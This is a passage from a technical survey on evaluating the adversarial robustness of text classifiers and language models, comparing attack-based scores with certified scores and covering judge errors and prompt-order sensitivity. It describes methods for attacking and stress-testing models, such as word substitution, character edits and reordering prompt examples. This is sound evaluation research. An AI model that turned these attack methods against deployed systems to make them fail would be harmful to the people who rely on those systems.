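|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.23% | 47.90% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% |
| SST-2 | 63.95% | 39.68% | 39.68% | 33.94% | 14.68% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% |
| Fake-News | 100.00% | 86.67% | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% |

On AG News, Charmer's score was 0.03 points too high, which is one missed text in 3,000 checks. The error was at most 0.17 points across all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier version, even though the largest SST-2 set here is more than six times as large as any of the synonym sets in which HotFlip missed counterexamples.

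A search can't overlook combinations when only one edit is allowed, so the number of changes that must work together probably matters more than the size of the set. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the attacks also differ. Charmer runs the model on the edits it shortlists, while HotFlip relies on gradient estimates. Also, none of these classifiers had been trained against Charmer.

### Safe inputs that the proof missed

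In the single-edit experiments, the scores disagreed mostly because IBP and LipsLev failed to prove many texts that were robust. On AG News, 47.87% of the texts were robust, and IBP proved 58% of these while LipsLev proved 68%. On SST-2, IBP proved 86% of the robust texts and LipsLev 37%. An evaluator who had only the Charmer and IBP scores for AG News would have seen a gap of about 20 points without knowing that nearly all of it came from robust texts that IBP failed to prove.

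Welbl and colleagues found a wider gap when they tested whether deleting premise words could raise a model's confidence. They trained the same attention model in six ways: ordinary training, data augmentation, entropy regularisation (which discourages very confident predictions), verifiable training, and two forms of adversarial training, one using the worst of 512 random deletions and the other using beam search. They could run the full oracle on SNLI inputs of up to 12 words.

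| Training | Beam search | Oracle | IBP | Share of robust inputs that IBP proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.37% | 5.13% | 4.34% | 85% |
| Data augmentation | 8.78% | 8.59% | 6.48% | 75% |
| Adversarial, random | 7.03% | 6.88% | 1.87% | 27% |
| Adversarial, beam search | 32.14% | 31.90% | 5.13% | 16% |
| Entropy regularisation | 9.28% | 8.90% | 8.35% | 94% |
| Verifiable | 20.94% | 20.68% | 19.29% | 93% |

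For the model trained against beam search, the beam-search score was only 0.24 points too high, while the IBP score was 26.77 points too low. Like the SST typo model, this model was tested with the same attack it was trained against, but here the attack's score was still accurate, possibly because these inputs are short and the beam could cover more of each perturbation set.

A common explanation for such low verified scores is that IBP bounds are tight only for models trained to make them tight. In the last column, IBP also proved 85% of the ordinary model's robust inputs, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. But only about 5% of inputs were robust for that model, and they may have been unusually easy to prove. IBP fails most clearly on the two adversarially trained models. Adversarial training lowers the loss on particular altered texts but does nothing to keep IBP's bounds tight,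 so a model can become more robust without becoming easier to verify. Welbl and colleagues also suggest that training against beam search fits the model in a way that leaves the bounds loose.

Xie and Alanwar directly measured how loose IBP's bounds are. They divided the drop in margin that IBP allows for by the largest drop that a very small change to the word vectors can cause, so a perfect bound would give a ratio of 1. For small networks, the ratio ranged from 508 to about 178,000 after ordinary training and from 1.65 to 2.01 after verifiable training. This strongly supports the common explanation, although the test used tiny changes to the vectors instead of real synonyms.

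Training a network for one proof method can also help a different method verify it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their networks for LipsLev, and IBP still verified 91% of the robust IMDB texts. Those networks had a single convolutional layer, so IBP's bounds had few layers over which to widen.

Verifiers that should be tighter than IBP can certify fewer inputs in practice. Xie and Alanwar tested CROWN-IBP, which adds linear limits to IBP, on recurrent networks they had trained with IBP. Under synonym substitution, CROWN-IBP certified between 9% and 48% of the reviews, while plain IBP certified between 38.5% and 59%. CROWN-IBP's limits inside the network were looser than those in Xie and Alanwar's version of IBP, and this looseness outweighed the benefit of the linear limits.

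### Models whose robust accuracy stayed unknown

Jia and colleagues allowed every word to change, which made the oracle impossible, so their experiments give only upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. They attacked each model with a genetic search and tried to certify it with IBP, on 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test examples. The table shows these bounds.

| Model | Ordinary | Data augmentation | Verifiable |
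|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word average | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |
| SNLI, word sum | 2.3–40.5% | 7.7–68.5% | 72.7–75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4–40.3% | 1.4–70.8% | 72.4–73.7% |

With verifiable training, robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but for the convolutional network trained with augmentation it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Jia and colleagues note that a stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or that the IBP bounds behind the lower figure might be loose. Both are plausible, since an attack overestimated robustness by 49 points in Huang's experiments and IBP underestimated it by 27 points in Welbl's.

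Against the verifiably trained convolutional network, the genetic attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Against the network trained with augmentation, it often succeeded only after changing many words. The perturbation set is huge, so a search can easily miss other counterexamples for that network that need many changes. This suggests that 35.2% is too high, but doesn't show by how much.

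When the attack succeeded against the verifiably trained network, the network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence on the original review in only 14% of cases. The figure was 92% for the network with ordinary training and 87% for the one trained with augmentation. High confidence on the original review was therefore a poor sign of robustness in these two networks, which IBP could not certify.

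Even when the ranges are wide, one model is certainly more robust than another on the same test examples if its verified accuracy is higher than the other's adversarial accuracy. The verifiably trained attention model is robust on at least 72.4% of the examples, so it beats the augmented one, which is robust on at most 70.8%. The genetic attack alone would have shown a lead of only 2.9 points and couldn't have ruled out that a stronger attack would reverse it. Augmentation looks far better than ordinary training on IMDB, but the ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't prove that it helped.

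Allowing a second edit also leaves only upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' character-level classifiers. The bounds for the most accurate AG News classifier were 13.93% and 46.47%. For one Fake-News classifier the range was much narrower, from 75.33% to 79.33%.

### When the best model depends on the score

Welbl and colleagues had only beam search and IBP to measure robustness on the full test sets, and their results there show how much can depend on the choice of score.

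| Training | SNLI: nominal, beam search, IBP | MNLI: nominal, beam search, IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22%, 3.36%, 2.83% | 60.00%, 8.77%, 7.77% |
| Data augmentation | 76.37%, 6.27%, 5.09% | 62.02%, 4.26%, 1.93% |
| Adversarial, random | 76.89%, 4.16%, 1.79% | 61.89%, 5.04%, 2.60% |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09%, 23.76%, 5.48% | 58.74%, 7.44%, 0.45% |
| Entropy regularisation | 77.32%, 6.28%, 5.82% | 60.74%, 9.47%, 8.83% |
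| Verifiable | 75.51%, 19.26%, 18.36% | 44.95%, 19.07%, 17.44% |

On SNLI, the model trained against beam search scores 4.5 points higher than the verifiably trained model under beam search but almost 13 points lower under IBP. The first model's robust accuracy is between 5.48% and 23.76%, and the second's is between 18.36% and 19.26%, so neither comparison shows which model is more robust.

On short inputs, where the oracle computes accuracy exactly, the model trained against beam search scores 31.90% and the verifiably trained model scores 20.68%. The first model is probably more robust on the full test set too. The verifiably trained model could be ahead only if beam search missed counterexamples for more than 4.5% of the test set, or about 440 examples, and on short inputs it missed them for 0.24%. But long premises have far larger perturbation sets, and HotFlip's failure on SST typos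 shows that a search can perform very badly on a large set when the model was trained against that search.

On MNLI, both scores put the verifiably trained model first. Its lead is certain because its verified accuracy, 17.44%, is far above every other model's beam-search score. Training against beam search lowered the beam-search score from 8.77% with ordinary training to 7.44%. MNLI premises are 6.2 words longer on average, which makes a typical set of possible deletions about 70 times as large. Welbl and colleagues use this to explain why random deletions did worse on MNLI, and it may also have made the beam's training examples less useful.

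The model with the higher score on MNLI is still hard to recommend because its nominal accuracy is only 44.95%. Its score could be higher partly because it relies less on the premise, which the deletion specification rewards, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The comparison is also complicated because, for every training method, the researchers picked the settings and stopping point that gave the best verified accuracy. This should favour the verifiably trained model, so it can't explain why that model scored lower than its rival under beam search on SNLI. It could explain some of the poor results on MNLI. The model trained against beam search reached only 0.45% verified accuracy there, so choosing a version by that score may have had little to do with how robust it was to deletions, and a version chosen by its beam-search score might have done better. The selection could also have favoured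 versions of the ordinary model with unusually tight bounds, which would help to explain why IBP verified 85% of the short inputs on which that model was robust.

IBP can also rank models in exactly the wrong order. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three versions of each classifier, which differ in how they measure the length of a vector. With p = 1, the length is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates; with p = 2, it is the ordinary Euclidean length; and with p = ∞, it is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. These are the SST-2 results for one edit.

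| Version | Oracle | IBP | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% |
| p = 1 | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% |
| p = ∞ | 39.68% | 33.94% | 14.68% |

An evaluator who chose the version with the highest IBP score would get the least robust of the three. IBP proved robustness on 86% of the robust texts for that version and only 33% for the most robust one. An evaluator using LipsLev scores would choose the middle version. On AG News, LipsLev ranked all three versions correctly, while IBP swapped the last two. A higher verified accuracy proves more about a given model, but it doesn't show that the model is more robust than one with a looser proof.

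### An attack score below a certified score

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) tested Jia and colleagues' verifiable training with a second attack, PWWS, which ranks words by importance and replaces them greedily. The last column gives the verified accuracy Jia and colleagues reported.

| Model | Genetic attack | PWWS | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
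| IMDB, convolutional | 75.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 64.7% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, word sum | 75.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 73.7% | 67.9% | 72.4% |

All four PWWS scores are lower than the corresponding verified scores, which would be impossible if both had been measured with the same model, test examples and perturbation set. This is probably because Dong and colleagues applied the language-model filter to the genetic attack but not to PWWS. PWWS could use substitutes that the certificates don't cover, so its successes don't show that any certificate is wrong. Differences between the two samples of 1,000 reviews might also contribute to the gap on IMDB, but not on SNLI, where both teams used the whole test set.

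The same experiments include a convolutional network trained on word swaps chosen by gradient, as in HotFlip. It scored 51.2% under the genetic attack and 74.1% under PWWS. Because PWWS had no filter, its perturbation set contains everything the genetic attack could produce. If both attacks used the same reviews, robust accuracy on PWWS's larger perturbation set can't be higher than 51.2%, so PWWS missed counterexamples for at least 22.9% of the reviews. The larger perturbation set lowered the attack scores of the verifiably trained models, but for this network PWWS's weaker search more than cancelled that effect.

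This network scores 4.6 points above the verifiably trained convolutional network under PWWS, but 23.8 points below it under the genetic attack. The genetic attack ranks the two models correctly on the filtered perturbation set, because the certificate guarantees that the verifiably trained network's worst-case accuracy is at least 74.2%, while the attack shows that this network's is at most 51.2%.

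Dong and colleagues' own method, ASCC-defense, trains on harmful mixtures of the vectors for a word's synonyms. Their convolutional network scored 78.2% under the genetic attack and 76.2% under PWWS, and they describe it as more robust than the verifiably trained one. Its attack scores are higher, but it has no certificate, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 78.2%, including below the 74.2% guaranteed for the other network. The method also uses a weight to push the mixtures towards real words, and the best weight was 10 under the genetic attack but 15 under PWWS.

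### Recent comparisons and the limits of small models

Studies from 2026 still report very different scores for the same model. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a convolutional network with a nominal accuracy of 76.83% scored 44.28% under the attack A2T, 27.58% under BAE and 5.82% under GAversary, the paper's own evolutionary search. GAversary changed about 21% of the words, compared with 13% to 14% for the other two, and needed six to eight times as many queries as A2T. Part of its advantage therefore comes from changing more words. The number of words changed can't explain the 16.7-point gap between A2T and BAE, because BAE changed slightly fewer. But those two attacks also propose different substitutes, so the gap can't be attributed to their search methods alone.

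*DecisionRobust* (2026) compares eight text-editing attacks on a decision model called Jev. On each of the four datasets where all eight attacks ran, Charmer had the highest success rate, even counting only altered texts that kept the correct label. It also used the most queries. This fits Charmer's near-perfect scores on single edits, but without an oracle the result shows only that Charmer missed fewer counterexamples than the other attacks. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) similarly treats a successful attack as clear evidence of vulnerability and a failed one as a result about a particular search.

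Certified scores are also still rising. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits both a model's gradient and how quickly the gradient changes, and reports up to 23.4% better certified accuracy against word substitution than earlier methods. A gain like this can come from a more robust model, tighter bounds or both, and the certified score alone doesn't show which.

Verified accuracy also depends on what surrounds the text. Xie and Alanwar trained a small recurrent network that was certified on about 75% of IMDB reviews when each review stood alone. When any number of copies of a neutral passage could come before the review, with synonym swaps in both, it was certified on 72.2%. They had trained this network for that situation, but some of their earlier models, trained with IBP on reviews alone, lost their certificates when the preceding text could be any length.

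All the models with exact or nearly exact scores are small, but this matters less for conclusions that need only a counterexample. One model with a 49-point gap proves that withstanding HotFlip attacks doesn't make a model robust, and three classifiers ranked in reverse order prove that choosing a model by its IBP score can lead to the wrong choice.

The sizes of the gaps are much less likely to carry over. Even within Huang's experiments, the difference between HotFlip and the oracle ranged from 0 to 49.1 points, so no fixed correction could convert an attack score into robust accuracy. Larger models would probably have looser IBP bounds, but it is harder to predict whether attacks would miss more or fewer counterexamples.

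Results can also vary between training runs of the same small model. When Xie and Alanwar added a training term for unlimited context to Mamba, a recurrent model, two of the three runs ended with nominal accuracy below 78%. A reversal of a few points in a single run, such as the beam-search result on SNLI, is therefore weaker evidence about the training methods than the 47-point difference on SST typos.

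Dong and colleagues also tested BERT, which is much larger than these networks, although small by current standards. With ordinary training, its accuracy on IMDB was 92.2% nominally and 16.4% under the genetic attack. With ASCC-defense, its nominal accuracy fell to 77.5%, but its accuracy under attack rose to 70.2%. They had no certificate for either version, so the robust accuracy of the ASCC-defense version could be anywhere from 0% to 70.2%.

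## Evaluating models that generate text

A classifier normally gives the same label each time it receives the same text. A large language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes, so one prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The answer is also free text, so the evaluator needs a way to decide whether it is correct. All four scores can be redefined for such models, but verified accuracy can be computed only in narrow cases.

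### Scores for random outputs

Let s(x) be the probability that the model's response to prompt x is correct. The specification has to state how often the model may fail, for example that s(x′) ≥ 0.9 for every x′ in the perturbation set B(x). With a threshold τ in place of 0.9, the scores become:

- nominal accuracy = the share of test prompts with s(x) ≥ τ
- adversarial accuracy = the share with s(x) ≥ τ for which the search found no x′ with s(x′) < τ
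- robust accuracy = the share with s(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ in B(x)
- verified accuracy = the share for which a verifier proved that s(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ in B(x)

The order of the scores stays the same if the evaluator knows s exactly. Most benchmarks instead report the average of s(x), which can be very different from nominal accuracy. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time has an average accuracy of 80%, but its nominal accuracy at τ = 0.9 is 0%.

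The evaluator estimates s from repeated responses. If a prompt failed more than 5% of the time, the chance of 59 correct responses in a row would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A run of 59 correct responses therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 correct responses in a row. To check 24 versions of a prompt against the 5% limit, the evaluator needs 24 × 59 = 1,416 responses. Checking more versions doesn't require a stricter test for each one, because the example passes only if all 24 versions pass, and any version that fails more than 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing.

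Many evaluators avoid this extra computation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Apart from rounding differences between machines, s(x) is then either 0 or 1, and the earlier definitions apply. But the score applies only to greedy decoding. A prompt that gets a right answer this way may still fail 30% of the time when the model samples.

### When the search finds the judge's errors

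A program can check a number or a multiple-choice letter, but for longer answers evaluators often use another language model as a judge. Using a judge can also remove some scoring errors. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They first scored the open-weight model Gemma-2 on school science questions by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so much of the apparent sensitivity to the template had come from the scoring method. However, *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that judges are themselves sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so evaluators need to measure how much variation the judge adds.

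Judge errors distort measured accuracy far more in a search than in an ordinary test. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, independently each time. On unchanged prompts, this lowers a perfect model's score from 100% to about 98%. A search that tries 500 variants of each prompt will find about ten false failures per prompt, and the chance of finding none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. The perfect model's measured adversarial accuracy will therefore be close to 0%, and is no longer an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A search guided by the judge's scores can be even less accurate, because it favours variants whose answers the judge grades wrongly.

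Random outputs cause a similar problem. If the model fails 2% of the time on every variant, drawing one response for each of 500 variants will produce about ten wrong answers, even though no variant violates a specification that allows 10% failures. The evaluator should draw new responses for each variant that produced a wrong answer and judge the variant only on those.

Adding a second judge, and counting a failure only when both judges report it, reduces false failures. If the second judge also wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, independently of the first, the expected number of false failures per input falls from ten to 0.2. About 18% of inputs would still have at least one. The judges' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but correct phrasing can mislead both. People should therefore read the reported failures for each input until they confirm one or have read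 them all. They should also read a sample of the answers that passed, because a judge that accepts wrong answers hides real counterexamples.

For an average score, the evaluator can correct for a judge's known error rates. If the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (share accepted − f) / (t − f).

With t = 98%, f = 5% and 88.7% of answers accepted, the true accuracy is 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in a more elaborate estimate that lets them vary between kinds of answer. This kind of correction doesn't work for a worst-case score, because the search has picked out the answers that the judge is most likely to get wrong. The rates may also differ on new text. In tests of judges for adversarial evaluations, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on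 one model's outputs to 58% on another's.

### Checking every prompt in a small set

Exhaustive checking remains possible when the perturbation set is a short list of prompts. Many prompts include a few solved examples before the question, and their order shouldn't affect the answer. Four examples have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on every order for 400 test items from four tasks. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference answer. The "worst order" columns show the average of each item's lowest score.

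| Examples in prompt | Orders | Average score | Worst order | Worst order after PEARL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 39.6 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, partly because more examples can be arranged in more orders, and the worst case is the minimum over all of them. PEARL trains the model against a small network that proposes difficult orders, and this network can also be used for heuristic search. Exhaustive search found an order that cut the score to half its average or less for more than 50% of items in one task and more than 80% in another. The network came close to those rates with far fewer trials.

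Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 orders. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used between 8 and 28 examples, so it tested only ten random orders for each of ten sets of examples. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders averaged about 2 points, and was 2.3 points for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. This is consistent with the drop of 29 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because Chen and colleagues took the worst order separately for each item, while Li and colleagues compared average accuracy over 500 questions, where gains and losses can cancel.

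Multiple-choice options can also be reordered. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks by rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. Four options need only four rotations, instead of all 24 orders. If A is the average accuracy over K orders, then

1 − K(1 − A) ≤ robust accuracy ≤ A.

Robust accuracy is lowest when every wrong answer falls on a different question. With four rotations and an average accuracy of 95%, robust accuracy is between 80% and 95%. With 24 orders, the same average gives no useful lower limit. Testing only rotations can also miss failures, so the share of questions on which a model changes its choice under rotations is only a lower bound on the share under all orders.

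Stable answers can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order of the answer options with its reverse made answers more stable, partly because the model kept choosing the same wrong option.

The set can also be a fixed list of prompt templates. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six datasets, under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions. The other 27% had at least one right and one wrong answer, so robust accuracy over the 12 templates was at most 73%. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates matter little, which is reasonable for average accuracy but not for robust accuracy. For Gemma-2 on the science questions, for example, average accuracy hardly changed between templates, yet correctness changed on 14% of the sampled questions.

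Testing only the template that was worst for another model would save time but could miss the worst case. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), different models had the same worst template on only about 43% of datasets.

### How far accuracy falls in recent models

Recent studies of rewording mostly test a fixed set of versions rather than search for the most harmful one. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four datasets and used two automatic checks to discard versions whose meaning had changed. They tested 13 models with greedy decoding. For factual questions, they accepted a verdict only if at least three of four judges agreed.

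| Model and dataset | Original wording | Average over rewordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 49.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

Rewording TruthfulQA questions lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy by only 2.6 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording was 17.8 points below its original accuracy. Qwen-3 8B's average accuracy rose, but its score on this stricter measure was 15.5 points below its original accuracy.

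Some of these failures may come from rewordings that changed the question. Annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two versions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If each question had five rewordings and 4% of all rewordings changed the question, about 18% of questions would have at least one invalid version. But a large gap remained when Faghih and colleagues applied stricter filters. A guided search over more rewordings could lower the scores further.

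Other studies report only average accuracy, and their results vary widely between models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions and to 54.5% on questions that referred to things indirectly. On the indirect questions, Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that few of its 34 models kept stable scores when questions were paraphrased, although the ranking of the 34 stayed largely the same.

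Changing the prompt's format can matter much more. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same 154 contract clauses with two prompts. With solved examples in the prompt, the model classified 83 correctly (53.9%), because it answered "yes" to almost everything. Without the examples, it classified 143 correctly (92.9%). It must have classified at least 72 correctly both times, so its robust accuracy over these two prompts was between 46.8% and 53.9%.

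By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from a law-school admission test with three prompts, and the model's accuracy was 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. The three error rates add up to 6.3%, so the model answered at least 93.7% of the questions correctly with all three prompts. High accuracy with each prompt can thus guarantee high worst-case accuracy over a short list of prompts, even when the individual answers are unavailable.

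Very long prompts give a search many more variants to try. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) put 2,000 items to be processed into a single prompt and tried seven orders on models including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The accuracy gap between orders was 42.6 to 74.1 points, depending on the model and the instructions. Seven is a tiny share of the possible orders, so an untested order could give even lower accuracy.

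### What certificates prove about large models

Interval and linear bounds become too loose in deep transformers to certify large language models. *BEAVER* instead explores the possible responses to one prompt, so it does not need to bound the network's internal values. It computes lower and upper limits on the probability of an acceptable response. With the threshold τ set to 0.9, it proves that the prompt meets the specification if the lower limit is at least 0.9. It proves that the prompt violates the specification if the upper limit is below 0.9. Otherwise the prompt stays undecided.

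The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Responses were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and each prompt to 500 or 2,500 forward passes. On the tasks with longer responses, each prompt took about two minutes. The program ran 32 prompts at once and finished 300 in under 25 minutes, using one H100 graphics processor, or two for the largest model. On a code-completion task, it left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Longer responses would be harder to evaluate because the number of likely partial responses grows with length.

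These limits are deterministic, but they hold only for the tested prompt and for sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. They also depend on the program that decides which responses are acceptable. *BEAVER* can use a language model as that judge if it always gives the same verdict on the same response, but then the proof is about the judge's verdicts, including any that are wrong. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders usually can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

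A certificate covers only one prompt, but an evaluator can get a worst-case result over a short list of prompts by certifying each one. Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways, so checking every order for 100 test items would mean certifying 2,400 prompts, which would take a little over three hours at the speed above. An item would count towards verified accuracy only if all 24 of its prompts passed.

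For larger sets, *BEAVER* draws 300 prompts at random from a stated distribution and calculates a confidence interval for the share of prompts that violate the specification. This gives a statistical guarantee about typical prompts, but rare counterexamples could remain, as with plain random testing. Even if all 300 prompts passed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of violations would be about 1%.

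*Lumos* (2025) uses *BEAVER*'s limits to bound the average probability of an acceptable response over a distribution of prompts. With 50 prompts and 95% confidence, its intervals over ten specifications averaged 0.39 to 0.90 for a Llama model and 0.52 to 0.76 for a Qwen model. Sampling one response per prompt with the default settings gave 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. These results are compatible because the default settings make some responses more likely, while the wider intervals cover everything the models could generate. Neither type of interval bounds the probability of an acceptable response to the worst prompt.

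Randomised smoothing covers every change within a budget, with a small chance of error from sampling. *BEAVER* cites earlier work that applies such statistical methods to language models, for changes to the prompt's tokens or their embeddings. The masking proof also works with random outputs, because identical masked copies have the same distribution of responses. Suppose a system masks a random part of an n-word prompt, leaves k words visible and generates one response, which the evaluator compares with a fixed reference answer. Replacing one word can lower the probability of a correct response by at most k/n. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 after the change, the system can leave at most 10% of the words visible, which is too few for most questions.

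A vote over many masked copies needs only a majority to agree, so each copy can leave more words visible, but the answers must be short enough to match exactly. This suits maths problems, where correct solutions end in the same number, better than essays, since two correct essays will hardly ever be identical. The vote also takes a lot of computation. With 4,000 copies, as in some of the classifier experiments, and 500 tokens per response, certifying one question would take two million generated tokens.

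## Combining the methods and reporting the result

A valid counterexample settles that an example is not robust, and a sound proof settles that it is. Often an evaluator finds neither at first, so it makes sense to use several methods in turn and sort the test set into three groups: proved robust, broken and unresolved. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every unchanged text, which gives nominal accuracy. Count each mislabelled text as broken, since the original belongs to its own perturbation set.
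2. Run the cheapest sound proof on the other examples.
3. Attack every example that has no proof. Confirm each counterexample by running the model on it again and checking that the change is valid.
4. For the examples that remain, test every allowed version if the set is small enough. Otherwise, try a tighter proof, such as branch-and-bound.
5. Record whatever is left as unresolved.

Robust accuracy is at least the share of examples that a verifier or full enumeration proves robust, and at most that share plus the unresolved share.

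The scoring rules of the annual verifier contest also discourage tools from guessing on hard cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero. A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

### Why the cheap proof comes first

No example can have both a sound proof and a valid counterexample, so the proof and the attack settle the same examples in whichever order they run. Only the cost changes. Suppose method 1 costs c₁ seconds per example and settles a share s₁ of them, and method 2 costs c₂ and settles s₂. Running method 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − s₁)c₂ per example, and running method 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − s₂)c₁. Method 1 should go first if

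c₁/s₁ < c₂/s₂,

which means that it costs less per example settled.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed the Lipschitz certificate LipsLev and the attack Charmer on their most accurate AG News classifier, which labels 748 of 1,000 texts correctly. With one edit allowed, LipsLev takes 0.0097 seconds per text and proves 388 of the 748 robust, or about 0.02 seconds per text proved robust. Charmer takes 7.32 seconds per text and breaks 126, or about 43 seconds per text broken.

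The exhaustive oracle takes 29.12 seconds per text. Running it on all 748 texts would take about six hours, and on only the 360 without a proof, 2.9 hours. If Charmer first removes the 126 it can break, the attack and the oracle together take 2.6 hours. These estimates use average times, but the oracle can stop early on a fragile text, so the attack might save less time or none. The attack matters much more when the perturbation sets are too large for the oracle. IBP would be a poor first step here because it is slower than the exact check.

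Some verifiers run an attack first, which can save computation when a quick gradient search works well. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 contest, runs a gradient attack, then tries two increasingly tight linear proofs, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the problem. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. Simple methods can therefore settle a large part of a test set, but the rest may need much more elaborate ones.

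If the evaluator runs the proof first and attacks only the examples left without one, the attack can't expose a faulty verifier. The evaluator should therefore also attack a random sample of the examples that have a proof. A counterexample to any of them would mean that the verifier is wrong or that the two methods use different perturbation sets. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample.

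### A worked case

Suppose a model labels 820 of 1,000 test examples correctly. A fast proof method certifies 430 of these as robust, and an attack succeeds on 250 of the other 390. Exact checking then resolves 60 of the remaining 140, showing that 45 are robust and 15 are not.

| After this step | Proved robust | Broken | Unresolved | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0 | 180 | 820 | 0–82.0% |
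| Cheap proof | 430 | 180 | 390 | 43.0–82.0% |
| Attack | 430 | 430 | 140 | 43.0–57.0% |
| Exact checking | 475 | 445 | 80 | 47.5–55.5% |

If the verifier is sound, robust accuracy on these 1,000 examples must lie between 47.5% and 55.5%. Robust accuracy on new texts is less certain, because another 1,000 examples would give a somewhat different result. For 1,000 random examples and a score near 50%, the usual standard-error formula gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points. Widening the range by this margin at both ends gives 44.4% to 58.6% for new texts.

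The evaluator should report the sampling margin separately from the unresolved share, because they need different remedies. More computation on the same examples can narrow the 8-point range but leaves the sampling margin at about 3 points. Testing 4,000 examples would halve the margin, but the range would still be 8 points wide if the same methods again left 8% unresolved.

Small test sets make the sampling error easy to see. On the first 50 Fake-News texts, one of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' classifiers had a nominal accuracy of 98.0% and a LipsLev score of 91.3% for one edit. On the first 1,000 texts, these scores were 95.9% and 88.9%. Another classifier labelled all 50 texts correctly, so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a model with a true accuracy of 94.2% would also label all 50 correctly about one time in 20, so the formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%.

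### Weak attack or loose proof?

In the worked case, 140 examples remain unresolved after the attack. The evaluator can strengthen the attack and the proof in turn to find out which was too weak to resolve them.

A larger search budget is the easiest thing to try. If adversarial accuracy keeps falling as the limit rises from 1,000 queries to 2,000 and then 4,000, the original attack was too weak. A score that stops falling is harder to interpret, because the search method may have reached its limit while a different method could still lower the score. When Yoo and colleagues varied the query limit on two sets of reviews, word-importance ranking did well within a few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it at higher limits.

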